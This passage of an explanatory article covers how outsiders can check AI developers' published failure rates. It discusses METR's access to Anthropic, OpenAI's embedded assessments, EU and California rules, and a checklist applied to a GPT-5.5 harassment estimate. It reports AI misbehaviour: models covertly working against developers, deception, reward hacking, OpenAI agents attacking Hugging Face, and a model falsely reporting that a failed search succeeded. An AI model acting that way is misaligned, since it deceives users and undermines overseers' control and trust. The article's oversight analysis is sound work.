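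It is less clear whether METR can read users' conversations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says customer data is off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, another version of the Reuters story, says Anthropic can have customer data redacted from METR's reports. If NDTV's version is right, METR could examine how Anthropic calculates a failure rate but could not draw its own sample of conversations to check it.

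Anthropic has separately let outsiders study real conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without receiving the raw transcripts. The sample excluded business and API customers. Such a pilot can answer new questions about how people use Claude, but researchers can't check whether a grader has labelled an answer correctly without reading it.

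OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
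| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work comes closest to checking production rates. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could find, for example, that a definition of deception leaves out an important case. But none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, includes recalculating a failure rate from a new sample of ChatGPT conversations.

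Critics argue that OpenAI still controls too much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that the company has approved. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

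Time also limits what outsiders can check. Outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers' judgement.

A narrower option is for an auditor to read samples under a confidentiality agreement. METR has already worked with confidential material from Anthropic. For a review published in March 2026, it received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented publicly on the redactions (METR, 2026). For an earlier review, it received unredacted samples from Anthropic's alignment assessments of Claude 4.

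To let an auditor check a production rate, the developer could list the eligible turns and the auditor could choose the random numbers that select the sample. The developer then couldn't redraw the sample after seeing a bad result. Once the grader had labelled the sample, the auditor would read 200 flagged answers along with the model's reasoning, and no conversation would have to leave the company. If 150 were real failures, an estimated 75% of flags would be correct, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. At five minutes per answer, the reading would take about 17 hours. Estimating how many failures the grader missed would take much longer.

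### What regulators require

European and Californian rules cover some behaviour after release, but neither requires companies to publish how often their models deceive ordinary users.

Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to monitoring their most advanced models after release and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They also commit to giving independent evaluators access to these models and, where available, to their chains of thought. That access could help with hidden reasoning, but the evaluators would still need a source of realistic conversations. The commitments concern large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a company could comply without counting how often its models fabricate facts.

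California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. A model's deception counts as such an incident only in narrow circumstances, such as when the model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model telling a user that a failed search succeeded would not normally count.

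In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, and neither do OpenAI's own misalignment reports.

### A checklist for a published rate

Until outsiders can draw their own samples, readers have to judge a rate by what the developer discloses about it. The table applies eight questions to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, which estimates that 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the company's harassment policy.

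| Question | GPT-5.5 report |
|---|---|
| Whose conversations does the rate describe? | Recent GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic in ChatGPT, with new answers from GPT-5.5 |
| What did the developer exclude? | No list of exclusions with the estimate |
| What is the unit? | Conversation turns |
| How accurate is the grader? | No error rates for the ChatGPT graders, though OpenAI suspects false positives for fabricated facts |
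| Did the grader read the reasoning? | Not stated with the estimate |
| How wide is the interval? | No interval or sample size in the text |
| Did the developer make the prediction in advance? | Yes, before release |
| Did it report the outcome afterwards? | No. OpenAI later said its methods had changed too much for a fair check |

Without the sample size, outsiders can't tell how precise the estimate is. If OpenAI replayed 100,000 turns, the estimate is based on about 56 flags, and its 95% interval is roughly ±26% of the estimate. If it replayed 10,000, the estimate is based on only five or six flags, and the interval is more than ±80%.

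The question about reasoning matters less for harassment than for the report's estimates of deception.

The 0.056% figure is still good evidence that GPT-5.5 harasses users in far fewer than 1% of its answers. It is too imprecise to show that GPT-5.5 does so less often than GPT-5.4, whose observed rate was 0.063%. OpenAI's final forecast of GPT-5.4's harassment rate was too low by a factor of 1.7, and an error of that size would be far larger than the difference between the two models.
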